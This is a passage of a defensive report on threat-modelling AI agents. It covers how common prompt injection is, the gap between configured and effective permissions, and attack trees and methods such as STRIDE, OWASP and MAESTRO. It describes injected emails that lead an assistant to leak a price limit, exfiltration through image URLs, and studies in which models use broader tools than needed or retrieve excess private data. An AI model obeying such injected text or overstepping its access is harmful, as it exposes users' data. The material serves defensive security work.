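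To prevent attacks like EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral suggest, among other measures, wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything inside them. Like the roles in a prompt, these tags work only if the model follows the instruction. Information-flow tracking instead keeps its labels outside the model, so the harness can enforce the rule even if the model has followed the malicious text.

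McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed and that no mainstream agent harness had adopted such a design. A company can still apply the idea by hand at a few important points where data leaves its systems. For example, the retailer could block its buying assistant from emailing suppliers in any session that has opened a pricing document. The same approach would have stopped the push in Mandiant's test if the label on the internal repositories had named the accounts allowed to receive them.

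### Prompt injection in the wild

Researchers have shown many of these paths in tests. How often attackers use them is harder to establish.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people reviewed the results. Phrase matching alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

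Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and some told the reader's AI assistant to delete files. The researchers found little sophistication and thought that many of the people writing them were experimenting. The number classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, and no web archive contains private email.

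Check Point Research cites another scan that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or roughly one for every 78,000. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that a human visitor never sees. An employee who checks a website before sending an agent there would probably miss these hidden injections.

In Check Point's own monitoring of prompts, detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to close to 1 percent of observed prompts. The rate for short texts stayed broadly stable. Since web pages and documents make prompts longer, the company considers the pattern consistent with more indirect injection.

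The rate could also have risen because Check Point's customers or detection rules changed, or because of false alarms of the kind Google had to remove. It covers only prompts that Check Point's products observed, which may not resemble those at other companies. A detection also doesn't show that a model obeyed the text. Check Point benefits from a rising figure because it sells protection against these attacks, although that doesn't make the figure wrong.

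There is much less evidence of completed attacks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam advertisement with hidden text instructing an AI reviewer to approve it. The researchers called it the first reported case of its kind in the wild, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker. They rated the attacks they found by the attacker's intent because they had little information on which ones worked.

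Mandiant's report provides the clearest link between prompt injection and real intrusions. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant responded to incidents in which TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners. The group also used stolen credentials and malicious packages, and Help Net Security's account does not separate the damage done by each technique.

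The figures show that people are trying prompt injection, and probably trying it more often. They don't measure how likely a particular company is to lose data. A low rate across the public web is weak evidence that the retailer is safe, because its support agent reads email from anyone and a fraudster who targets it needs to write only one message.

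## Working out what the agent can do and how much harm it could cause

A fraudster's message can do no more harm than the agent's permissions allow, so the team next has to find out what those permissions are. The settings page is a poor guide because it shows what someone meant to grant, and the agent may have received more.

### Configured permissions and effective rights

An agent's effective rights are the actions other systems let it take. These often differ from its configured permissions, which are the ones stated in its settings or description, when the agent uses a credential that someone created for another purpose.

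Obsidian Security's *Agentic AI Threats* (2026) describes a hypothetical Salesforce agent that summarises open sales opportunities and flags customers who may not renew. An administrator builds the agent, and it runs on the administrator's credentials no matter who uses it. It is meant to read opportunity records, but its credentials also give it access to contracts, pricing rules and records related to pay, so any salesperson could use it to see information that Salesforce would otherwise withhold. Obsidian sells software that looks for such agents, but the example describes an ordinary confused deputy problem.

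Sometimes a service offers no permission narrow enough for the job. *OAuthHub* (2026) compared what apps in Google's marketplace request with what they need, and found that Slack's add-on for Google Drive can see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although it only needs to create files and change who can open them. If an agent has a permission this broad, a company can limit the damage by giving the agent its own Drive account with only the files it needs.

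### Listing effective rights

The list should cover everything the agent can make happen, including rights that come from the machine it runs on.

| Source of the right | What to list | A right that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool the harness offers the model | A tool that arrived with a connector and that nobody uses |
| Actions inside a tool | Each operation, and the values the model can choose | A database tool that accepts any query, including deletions |
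| Shell and network | Every command the agent's account can run and every address it can reach | A standard program that copies files to another server |
| Host machine | Files, stored secrets and services the machine can reach | A cloud credential available to every program on the machine |

An entry such as "ticket system" is too coarse. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks, so each needs its own entry. A shell needs even more care because an agent can use it to write programs that do what its other tools don't allow. The agent's rights are therefore those of the operating-system account it runs under.

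The team should also list any permission the agent could use to gain more permissions. If an agent can edit its own configuration or create access tokens, it may be able to reach systems that nobody connected to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

The team should then test the list, most directly by using the agent's credentials to attempt each action in a test environment without involving the model. If the test goes through the model, a refusal may reflect only the model's training, and a differently worded request might succeed. The team should treat an action as possible unless something outside the model blocks it.

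File access is worth testing separately, because a tool that runs on the agent's machine may be able to open files unrelated to its job. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a method for testing MCP servers that infers which files each tool needs, runs the tool, and checks whether the response contains the contents of any test files outside that set. The retailer could do the same by hand with a dummy password file.

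Running a tool can reveal vulnerabilities that scanning its code misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code scanner caught the two written in Python but missed all seven written in JavaScript, which it could not parse properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed those seven. Nine servers are too few to give a general detection rate, but the test shows that a clean report may mean only that the scanner could not read the code.

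### Access is not authority

Even a complete list of rights shows only what the agent can do. Whether it should do those things depends on its task and on who is asking.

OpenAI illustrates this with the invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional invoice software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may go ahead, and checks on the vendor and amount would not show that the payment is outside its task.

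The agent needs the right to pay ordinary invoices, so the company has to tie that right to the task rather than remove it. For example, the payment system could require an approved invoice for every payment, and the renewal would not have one.

In the Five Eyes agencies' example, a patching agent deletes firewall logs when an insider asks it to "clean up". The agent doesn't need write access to those logs to install patches, so the organisation can remove that access. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The insider also lacks the authority to make the request, so the agent would need to check the requester's rights as well as its own.

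Models also tend to use more access than a task requires even when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three tools with narrow rights and three with broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30 percent of cases while a narrow one was still available. Three models stayed below 10 percent.

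The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see whether the models would escalate to broader ones. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 cases, but did so in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The tasks and tools were artificial, so these figures don't predict how often a company's agent would do the same. They are still a reason to test an agent while some of its tools are failing, because an agent that behaves well when its tools work may act differently during an outage.

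Models can make these choices for mundane reasons. According to *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, they prefer tools that need fewer arguments. They also use a tool that covers many resources when they could call a narrower one repeatedly, and switch to a more powerful tool because an optional feature is missing.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling models how much privilege each tool carries cut premature use of powerful tools by half to two-thirds on the larger models. But most models mainly delayed using these tools until they had tried the standard ones, so if the retailer never wants its agent to use a powerful tool, it should leave that tool disconnected.

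Agents can over-collect data in the same way. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in eight areas involving private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the user's request authorised. The excess grew as the researchers added tools, though less than proportionally. The specificity of the request was the best predictor of severity, so the wording of a task affects how much private data ends up in the prompt.

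### Three measures of harm

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the company enforces its controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision is needed.

The guide applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the retailer builds such an agent, and it can read all 80,000 customer cases and their attachments, open web pages that customers link to, and address a draft to anyone. An employee must approve each email before it goes out.

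Even with this approval, the agent could leak data through a web address, as in the EchoLeak attack, because no one approves the pages it opens. The retailer therefore considers a narrower design in which the agent can read only the case assigned to it, cannot open web pages, and can address drafts only to the customer in that case.

| Measure | Original design | Narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | 80,000 cases, any email address, any website | One case, one customer's address |
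| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of any case through a web address, or a harmful email that an employee approves by mistake | A harmful email to one customer that an employee approves by mistake |
| Maximum completed effect | The contents of many cases reach an attacker's website | The agent saves a bad draft |

Both designs have the same email approval. It limits only one of the two routes by which data can leave, so it makes little difference to the worst case until the retailer closes the other. Even in the narrower design, the harness has already sent the customer's case to the model supplier in the prompt by the time the employee can reject a draft, and rejecting the draft can't undo that.

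The harmful email counts towards the effective blast radius because reviewers make mistakes, but not towards the maximum completed effect, because the agent cannot send it unless the employee approves it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, makes the same distinction for a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but may not send it before approval. That agent's maximum completed effect is a queued payment instruction.

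Two mistakes can make this measure look too small. One is to count a decision as independent when the agent can influence it, or when it comes from a second agent that has read the same malicious text. The other is to count a single action when the agent can repeat it. If an agent can issue refunds of up to £100 without approval, and nothing limits the number, 500 refunds of £100 would cost £50,000 before anyone had to make a decision. The total loss then depends on how quickly the agent acts and how soon someone stops it.

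### How tools combine

A tool that seems safe alone can become dangerous when the agent combines it with another. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, or ten pairs for five tools.

Suppose the retailer gives an operations assistant these five tools:

- The case reader opens any customer's case.
- The emailer sends text to any address.
- The shell runs commands in a container that has no network connection, secrets or customer data.
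- The web client requests any web address and can save what it receives in the container.
- The refund tool pays a customer up to £100.

The matrix shows the harm that each pair of tools could cause together but neither could cause alone. "None" means only that combining the two tools adds no new harm, so the team still has to assess each tool separately.

| | Emailer | Shell | Web client | Refund tool |
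|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case reader** | Emails private cases to an outsider | None | Leaks private cases in a web address | Pays a refund that a customer's message dictated |
| **Emailer** | | None | Sends an email that a web page dictated | None |
| **Shell** | | | Downloads and runs an outsider's program | None |
| **Web client** | | | | Pays a refund that a web page dictated |

Six of the ten pairs create a new harm, and four of those six include the web client. Removing the web client, or limiting it to a few pages that outsiders can't edit, would prevent more of these harms than restricting any other tool. The retailer might otherwise have started with the refund tool because it handles money.

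The entries depend on how the company has set up each tool. If the container could reach the refund service and held its key, a script could issue refunds without using the refund tool, and perhaps without being subject to the tool's £100 limit. OpenAI similarly warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls on the agent's other tools.

Looking only at pairs of tools can miss a theft that needs a chain of three, one for each property in Willison's test. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found 1,062 (8.7 percent) that could serve in such a chain, spread across 27.2 percent of the servers. The study counted available tools, so it doesn't show how many companies have installed a working combination.

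An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 possible groups of three, too many to review one by one. The team can instead label each tool by what it does, such as reading private data or sending data out, and examine combinations of labels. The review should include places where one tool leaves data that someone else can pick up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an agent that writes sensitive data to a log that an attacker later reads. It also notes that such leaks are hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate on its own.

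### Ranking actions

The team now needs to decide which harmful actions on its list to deal with first. A quick way to start is to separate tools that read from tools that change something. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied a similar division to 177,436 public MCP tools. Tools that directly modify their surroundings, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Some of these tools carry out financial transactions.

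An agent can also do lasting harm by reading data, because a company can't always undo a disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards.

One simple method is to score an action's impact, difficulty of reversal and difficulty of detection from 1 to 3 each, with 3 the worst, and multiply the scores. The table applies this method to five actions that the retailer's agents might take by mistake or under an attacker's influence.

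| Action | Impact | Hard to reverse | Hard to detect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete firewall logs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Email one customer's case to another | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Delete the order database and its backups | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Refund £100 to the wrong person | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Save a misleading draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The misdirected email scores 2 for impact because it exposes one person's private details. It scores 3 for reversal because the retailer can't make the recipient forget them, and 2 for detection because the recipient might not complain.

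The ranking wrongly places losing the order database, which could close the business, below one misdirected email, because everyone would notice the loss at once. Multiplying the scores also treats a 3 as three times as bad as a 1, which the scale doesn't justify. The retailer can correct for this by requiring approval for any action that scores 3 for both impact and reversal, whatever the product of its scores.

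Likelihood can also distort the result, because the team has little evidence of how often attackers will target a particular agent, and a low guess could cancel out a severe impact. It's safer to record likelihood separately and use it to choose between actions with similar consequences.

Teams tend to score detection too optimistically when they assume someone will recognise the agent's actions in the logs. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey report *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations said they could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. An organisation in that position should probably score most quiet actions as 3 for detection.

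A single score can also hide differences between permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes two Microsoft permissions that are each sufficient for a task and as narrow as the task allows. Neither includes everything the other permits, yet Microsoft's privilege scale gives them the same value. The retailer could face a similar choice if its support agent could find a delivery date in either the order records or the courier's messages. The order records might expose what people bought, while the messages might expose when they are away from home. An equal score would not help the retailer choose between these risks.

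### How common are excessive rights?

The most detailed measurement, *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 68,312 working agent skills from public marketplaces. The system generated tasks for each skill, looked for sensitive actions that a task did not authorise or need, and reran the skill without those actions to see whether it still worked. It confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills (9.6 percent). One skill, described as charting a user's working sessions, also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

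A language model made many of these judgements, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 flagged skills by hand and estimated that about 94 percent of the findings were valid. In more than three-quarters of the flagged skills, the excess came entirely from the written instructions, so a scanner that examined only scripts would have missed it. The result applies to marketplace skills, and the rate may differ for skills a company writes itself.

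People's accounts hold much access that they don't use, and an agent may inherit it. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analysed 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days and found that people used 4 percent of the access they held. Oso sells authorisation software, but it based this finding on usage records rather than opinions. The unused 96 percent somewhat overstates the excess, because people need some rights they rarely use, such as the right to restore a backup or close the annual accounts.

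Survey figures are more alarming, but they are weaker evidence. Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders and reported 4.5 times as many incidents at companies with over-privileged AI. Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* gives the incident rates as 76 percent and 17 percent. Respondents judged for themselves whether their AI had too much access, and those who had suffered an incident may have been more likely to say it did. The survey also covered much more than agents, since Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included compliance automation and incident detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

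Obsidian Security claims that 90 percent of agents hold excessive privileges, but it describes neither its sample nor its method, so the claim is not useful as evidence.

None of these sources compares the rights of a representative sample of company agents with what their tasks need. A company can check its own agents by comparing their effective rights with the access logs and asking each agent's owner to justify any right the agent hasn't used. The logs alone don't show which rights are necessary, because an agent may have used a right that its task never required.

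## Choosing a method for finding threats

Once the team knows what an agent can do, it can search systematically for ways those rights might cause harm. The published aids for this search overlap, but some are lists of things that can go wrong and others are procedures for working through a system. A list is useful only when someone applies it, and a team that follows a procedure without a list has to rely on what its members already know.

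The methods are easiest to compare on one small system. Suppose the retailer gives each of its buyers an assistant that reads the buyer's email, searches the company's shared files and sends messages inside and outside the company. The assistant keeps no notes between sessions. The shared files include the highest price the retailer will pay for packaging, which a packaging supplier would like to know.

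A good method should help the team find the following attack. The supplier hides instructions in an email. When the buyer asks for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant follows the supplier's instructions, searches the files for the price limit and sends it to the supplier.

### STRIDE, component by component

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. Analysts usually combine it with a data-flow diagram and ask which of the six could affect each outside party, process, data store and data flow. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a de facto baseline for security threat modelling.

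| Category | Meaning | A threat to the buyer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster forges a supplier's email address |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An employee alters a contract in the shared files |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The log can't show whether the buyer or the assistant wrote a message |
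| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who may not see it | The file search returns salary records |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A huge attachment uses up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | The file search runs under an administrator's account |

These findings are useful, and the retailer could probably fix the file-search account the same day, but none of them describes the supplier's attack. A study by Scandariato and colleagues, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, also found that STRIDE was relatively time-consuming and that analysts using it missed threats.

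*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, reinterprets each category for those systems and scores severity separately for each scenario. For example, an attack that wastes the model's tokens scores higher where the attacker needs no special privileges. An attacker needs none to target the buyer's assistant, because anyone can send it an email.

### Can every component pass while the attack succeeds?

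Schneider's conference talk *Every Component Passed Review* uses EchoLeak to argue that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its components passes review. Similarly, a review could approve the buyer's mailbox, file search and message tool, and confirm that only employees can call the model, but the supplier would still get the price limit.

In his written account, Schneider gives three reasons why STRIDE can miss such attacks. It has no category for planted text that influences the model later. It treats each threat separately, so it does not connect the email to the file search and the message. And it is better at finding something broken than a harmful combination of tools that all work as designed.

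But a team can apply STRIDE to the whole path. When the email enters the prompt, the supplier gains influence over a process that can search the retailer's files. The supplier has no right to search them, so this is elevation of privilege. When the assistant sends the price limit, that is information disclosure. Schneider himself writes that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant if a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not if it applies STRIDE to the attack path.

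The reply is right about the categories. The component review failed partly because its questions were too shallow. It checked that only employees can call the model, but not whose text the model would read. An analyst who asked who could influence each process would have noticed the supplier. But a team can apply STRIDE to a path only after someone has drawn it, and STRIDE doesn't include a method for finding paths. A team might easily spot the path in an assistant with three tools but miss it in one with twenty.

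Schneider is therefore persuasive about how teams tend to use STRIDE, but the problem lies more in reviewing one box in the diagram at a time than in STRIDE's categories. His evidence is his own experience of reviewing agents, a service he sells. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which threat-models a network-monitoring agent, argues more broadly that STRIDE, PASTA (an older method based on simulating attacks) and OWASP's lists do not cover an agent's reasoning. It bases this claim on earlier literature and does not test it.

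Applying STRIDE to paths still misses mistakes that involve no attacker. If the buyer asks the assistant to send the price limit to Anna in finance, the assistant might send it to Anna at the packaging company instead. The result is information disclosure, but a team looking for attackers would have had no reason to trace that path.

### Lists of threats

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The table lists each risk as a question about the buyer's assistant.

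| OWASP risk | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Can a supplier's email replace the buyer's request? |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Can the assistant send a message nobody asked for? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Does the file search use more than the buyer's own rights? |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Who can change the email connector? |
| Unexpected code execution | Could an attachment make the assistant run a program? |
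| Memory and context poisoning | Can today's email affect next week's answers? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Does another buyer's assistant trust this one's messages? |
| Cascading failures | Could one bad message spread to every buyer's assistant? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Will the buyer approve a draft without reading it? |
| Rogue agents | Would anyone notice if the assistant departed from its purpose? |

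Goal hijack covers the start of the supplier's attack, so a team using this list is unlikely to overlook that step. The team still has to work out that the hijacked assistant can find the price limit and send it out. It should also write down the specific event it has in mind, because people interpret the labels differently. For example, Schneider uses "rogue agents" to mean agents that turn bad in his article and agents that nobody approved in his slides.

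OWASP's Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide highlights four properties of agents: their output varies, they choose their own actions, their identity needs managing, and they communicate with one another. For example, when two buyers have assistants, one assistant can forward the supplier's instructions to the other, which then receives them from a trusted colleague's address.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists the stages of attacks on AI systems and the techniques attackers use at each stage. A team takes one attack and checks whether every step could work against its own system. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) criticise this approach because the team has to repeat the analysis for each attack and needs to see into every system involved. The retailer can't see into its model supplier's training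 systems, but it could still use ATLAS to plan a realistic test of an attack it already suspects.

The Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) groups threats into five domains: weaknesses in reasoning, threats that persist over time, unsafe execution, violations of trust boundaries, and evasion of governance. A companion framework, SHIELD, groups defences into six strategies. Schneider treats ATFAA's labels as an optional aid for reporting to people outside the security team. These labels would help the retailer describe the supplier's attack after someone has found it.

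### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent's technology into layers. For the buyer's assistant, they might contain:

- Foundation models: the model that the assistant rents from a supplier.
- Data operations: the mailbox, the shared files and the search index.
- Agent frameworks: the harness and its standing instructions.
- Deployment and infrastructure: the servers, network and credentials.
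- Evaluation and observability: the tests and logs.
- Security and compliance: the access policies and the rules on keeping email.
- Agent ecosystem: the connectors and the other buyers' assistants.

This map is good at exposing gaps. The team might realise at the fifth layer that nobody had planned to log which files the assistant opens. But the supplier's attack enters through the data, changes what the agent framework does and leaves through a connector. A team that completed one layer at a time could miss this attack for the same reason a component review can, so the team also has to examine the interactions between layers.

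### Starting from the assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose an asset-centred method that reverses the order used with ATLAS. The team doing the threat modelling first records what an attacker could do to each AI asset, then looks up which attacks those actions would make possible.

They define eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings that shape a model and its training), the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of those checks. They also define nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset:

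- Reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring something about it, or observing only when it is in use.
- Changing it freely, making limited changes, influencing it through something else, or contributing to it without being able to read it.
- Preventing others from using it.

"Contributing" fits prompt injection well. The supplier can't read the assistant's prompt but can add to it by sending an email, which lets the supplier influence the output. To learn the price limit, the supplier must also read part of that output, which the message tool makes possible. This attack would fail if the retailer removed either capability. The team can record the two capabilities as the attack's requirements and check its next agent for them without repeating the whole analysis.

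The method is well suited to a privileged third-party dependency because it covers components the team can't inspect. For each one, the team writes down what an attacker could have done to it before it arrived, and justifies that assumption. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept provenance records, the supplier's reputation and outside research as justifications, but these are not equally strong. A reliable provenance record can rule out some kinds of tampering, whereas Trivy's good reputation did not protect its users.

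The assets are all parts of an AI system, so the retailer still needs a conventional threat model for its credentials and payment systems. Somebody also has to keep the attack catalogue up to date, since the team can only match attacks listed in it.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows the ways an attacker could reach one goal. The goal is at the top, and each branch breaks it into smaller steps. An AND node requires all the steps below it, while an OR node requires only one.

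A vague goal such as "compromise the assistant" produces a vague attack tree. Schneider recommends writing the goal as a user story with a person, an aim and a consequence. Here the story could be "As a packaging supplier, I want the buyer's assistant to reveal its price limit, so that I can quote just below it." He also suggests writing stories for the agent itself, covering both the case where it goes wrong on its own and the case where an attacker has turned it against its user.

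The tree for this story has an AND node at the top:

- **AND: the supplier learns the price limit**
  - OR: instructions reach the prompt
    - in the text of an email
    - in an attachment
    - in a supplier's document in the shared files
  - The model follows the instructions
  - OR: the assistant finds the price limit
    - in the shared files
    - in a colleague's email
  - OR: the price limit reaches the supplier
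    - in a message the assistant sends
    - in the web address of an image that the chat window loads

There are 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12 complete routes. To stop them all, the retailer has to either block every option under one OR node or make it impossible for the model to follow the instructions, and nobody can guarantee the second. Counting the routes each control removes helps the retailer compare controls.

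| Control | Routes removed |
|---|---|
| Exclude suppliers' documents from the file search | 4 of 12 |
| Move price limits out of the searchable files | 6 of 12 |
| Stop the chat window loading images | 6 of 12 |
| Stop image loading and have the buyer approve every outside message | 12 of 12 |

The count assumes that each control works. The buyer might approve a harmful message without reading it properly, so the last row overstates the protection. A list of approved recipients could look just as effective on the tree, but it would include this supplier because the buyer writes to them regularly. Schneider's slides contain a similar mistake. They present one list of approved destinations as covering several kinds of data theft, including EchoLeak, although another slide shows an EchoLeak-style route through an approved domain.

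A tree can also include probabilities. In an example from Schneider's slides, a prompt-injection classifier blocks about 85 percent of attacks and a guardrail blocks about 70 percent, though neither figure has a source. If the two fail independently, 4.5 percent of attacks pass both (0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045).

But they may well share a cause of failure. If both use language models, wording that fools one may also fool the other. The general rule is:

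P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(guardrail fails, given that the classifier has failed)

In the worst case, every email that passes the classifier also passes the guardrail. The second probability is then 1, and 15 percent of attacks succeed, more than three times the first estimate. The guardrail's overall failure rate is still 30 percent, so testing each control separately would not reveal the problem.

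Retries also make a low figure misleading. With a 4.5 percent chance of success per email, a supplier who sent 20 emails would have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if the supplier learned nothing from earlier attempts.

The team can reduce the error by drawing a shared cause, such as "the same wording fools both filters", as its own node. Schneider advises at least two independent controls for every high-priority node. Two filters built on the same model shouldn't count as independent.

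### Schneider's five zones and eight steps

Schneider's procedure combines several of these aids. It begins by dividing the agent into five zones through which an attack can travel.

| Zone | What it contains in the buyer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Input surfaces | The buyer's requests, emails, attachments, files and tool descriptions |
| Planning and reasoning | The model's choice of what to do next |
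| Tool execution | Reading the mailbox, searching files and sending messages |
| Memory and state | The current conversation and, less obviously, the mailbox |
| Inter-agent communication | Messages that other buyers' assistants will read |

The last two zones contain threats even though the assistant keeps no notes and works alone. If it copies the supplier's instructions into a message, it may read that message again in the sent folder next week, so the mailbox works as a memory. The same message can also reach a colleague's assistant. The STRIDE table included neither route.

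The procedure then has eight steps, which Schneider groups into discovery (steps 1 to 3), formalisation (4 to 6) and validation (7 and 8):

1. Map the system to the zones and mark the trust boundaries.
2. List every way an attacker could put text into each zone.
3. Follow realistic attacks from zone to zone.
4. Draw attack trees for the most serious ones.
5. Label each node with the matching OWASP risk, and consult OWASP's advice on that risk.
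6. Choose controls and match them to requirements in AIUC-1, the certification standard, keeping any necessary control that the standard doesn't require.
7. Ask what happens if somebody bypasses or misconfigures each control, or adapts to it.
8. Check each type of session against Willison's three-property test, then use MAESTRO's layers and the OWASP guide's four properties to look for gaps.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to find the supplier's attack. The labels in steps 5 and 6 mainly help the retailer explain its controls to an auditor, so a small team could leave them out of an internal review. The team should keep step 7 because it would expose the weakness in the list of approved recipients.

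The procedure traces malicious text, so it could easily miss the message sent to the wrong Anna. STPA-Sec starts from unsafe actions instead of attackers, so it is better suited to that kind of mistake.

### What comparisons of methods have found

No published experiment appears to have given comparable teams the same agent and different threat-modelling methods; the existing studies are narrower. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper proposing an AI-assisted tool of that name, notes that there is also no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

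Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, come closest to comparing methods on agents. They used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to generate STRIDE threat models, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Another model compared the output with the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match it proposed.

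STRIDE-GPT fully covered 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. None of its 124 entries added a threat to the catalogue. It missed only one of the nine threats in which an action is attributed to the wrong authority, but it missed four of the ten that distort the meaning of a transaction and four of the seven that leave gaps in accountability. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 missed threats and, after settling one disagreement, judged them all valid and distinct.

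The result doesn't show that MAESTRO finds more threats than STRIDE. The researchers wrote the MAESTRO catalogue themselves and used it as the answer key, while the STRIDE threats came from five automated runs. The difference might have been smaller if a skilled team had used STRIDE or an automated tool had applied MAESTRO.

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether people agree on how serious a threat is. Eight raters each scored 15 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating. The raters were given the threats, so the test measured consistency in scoring, not whether different teams would find the same threats.

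Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small company's system, much like the buyer's assistant, that used language models to process customers' emails and attachments and to write market reports. They applied three methods designed for AI systems and compared the findings with OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications. Nine of the ten categories were relevant.

| Method | Categories covered | Found prompt injection? |
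|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework | 3 of 9 | No |
| ADMIn | 4 of 9 | Yes |
| ThreatFinderAI | 4 of 9 | Yes |

None of the three methods found supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom to act. These omissions are serious for an agent built from suppliers' components, and they show that even a method designed for AI can overlook what an agent can do. The test covered only one system, and the researchers decided which findings matched which category.

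Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, highest on all seven survey questions. They had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. They asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system.

### Tests of AI-assisted threat modelling

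A team could also ask a language model to find threats. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues tested this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), using two applications that contain 70 deliberate security flaws in total. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, used GPT-5 and covered 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, covered 39. It missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer-support feature, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found them all.

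The total for ThreMoLIA combines two configurations that received extra project documents. In the more equal comparison, with only a diagram of the larger application, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of 63 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 35. The researchers did not penalise false positives, so a tool could have improved its score by listing more threats. They renamed the applications to reduce the chance that GPT-5 would recognise them from its training data, but it might still have done so.

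False positives take up a team's time, and people may not catch them. In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), 41 participants judged whether proposed threats were valid in two scenarios. The groups with access to a language model reported more false positives. All 21 participants who received the model's advice took its first answer, but only 2 of them had hands-on security experience, so the result could reflect inexperience as much as poor advice.

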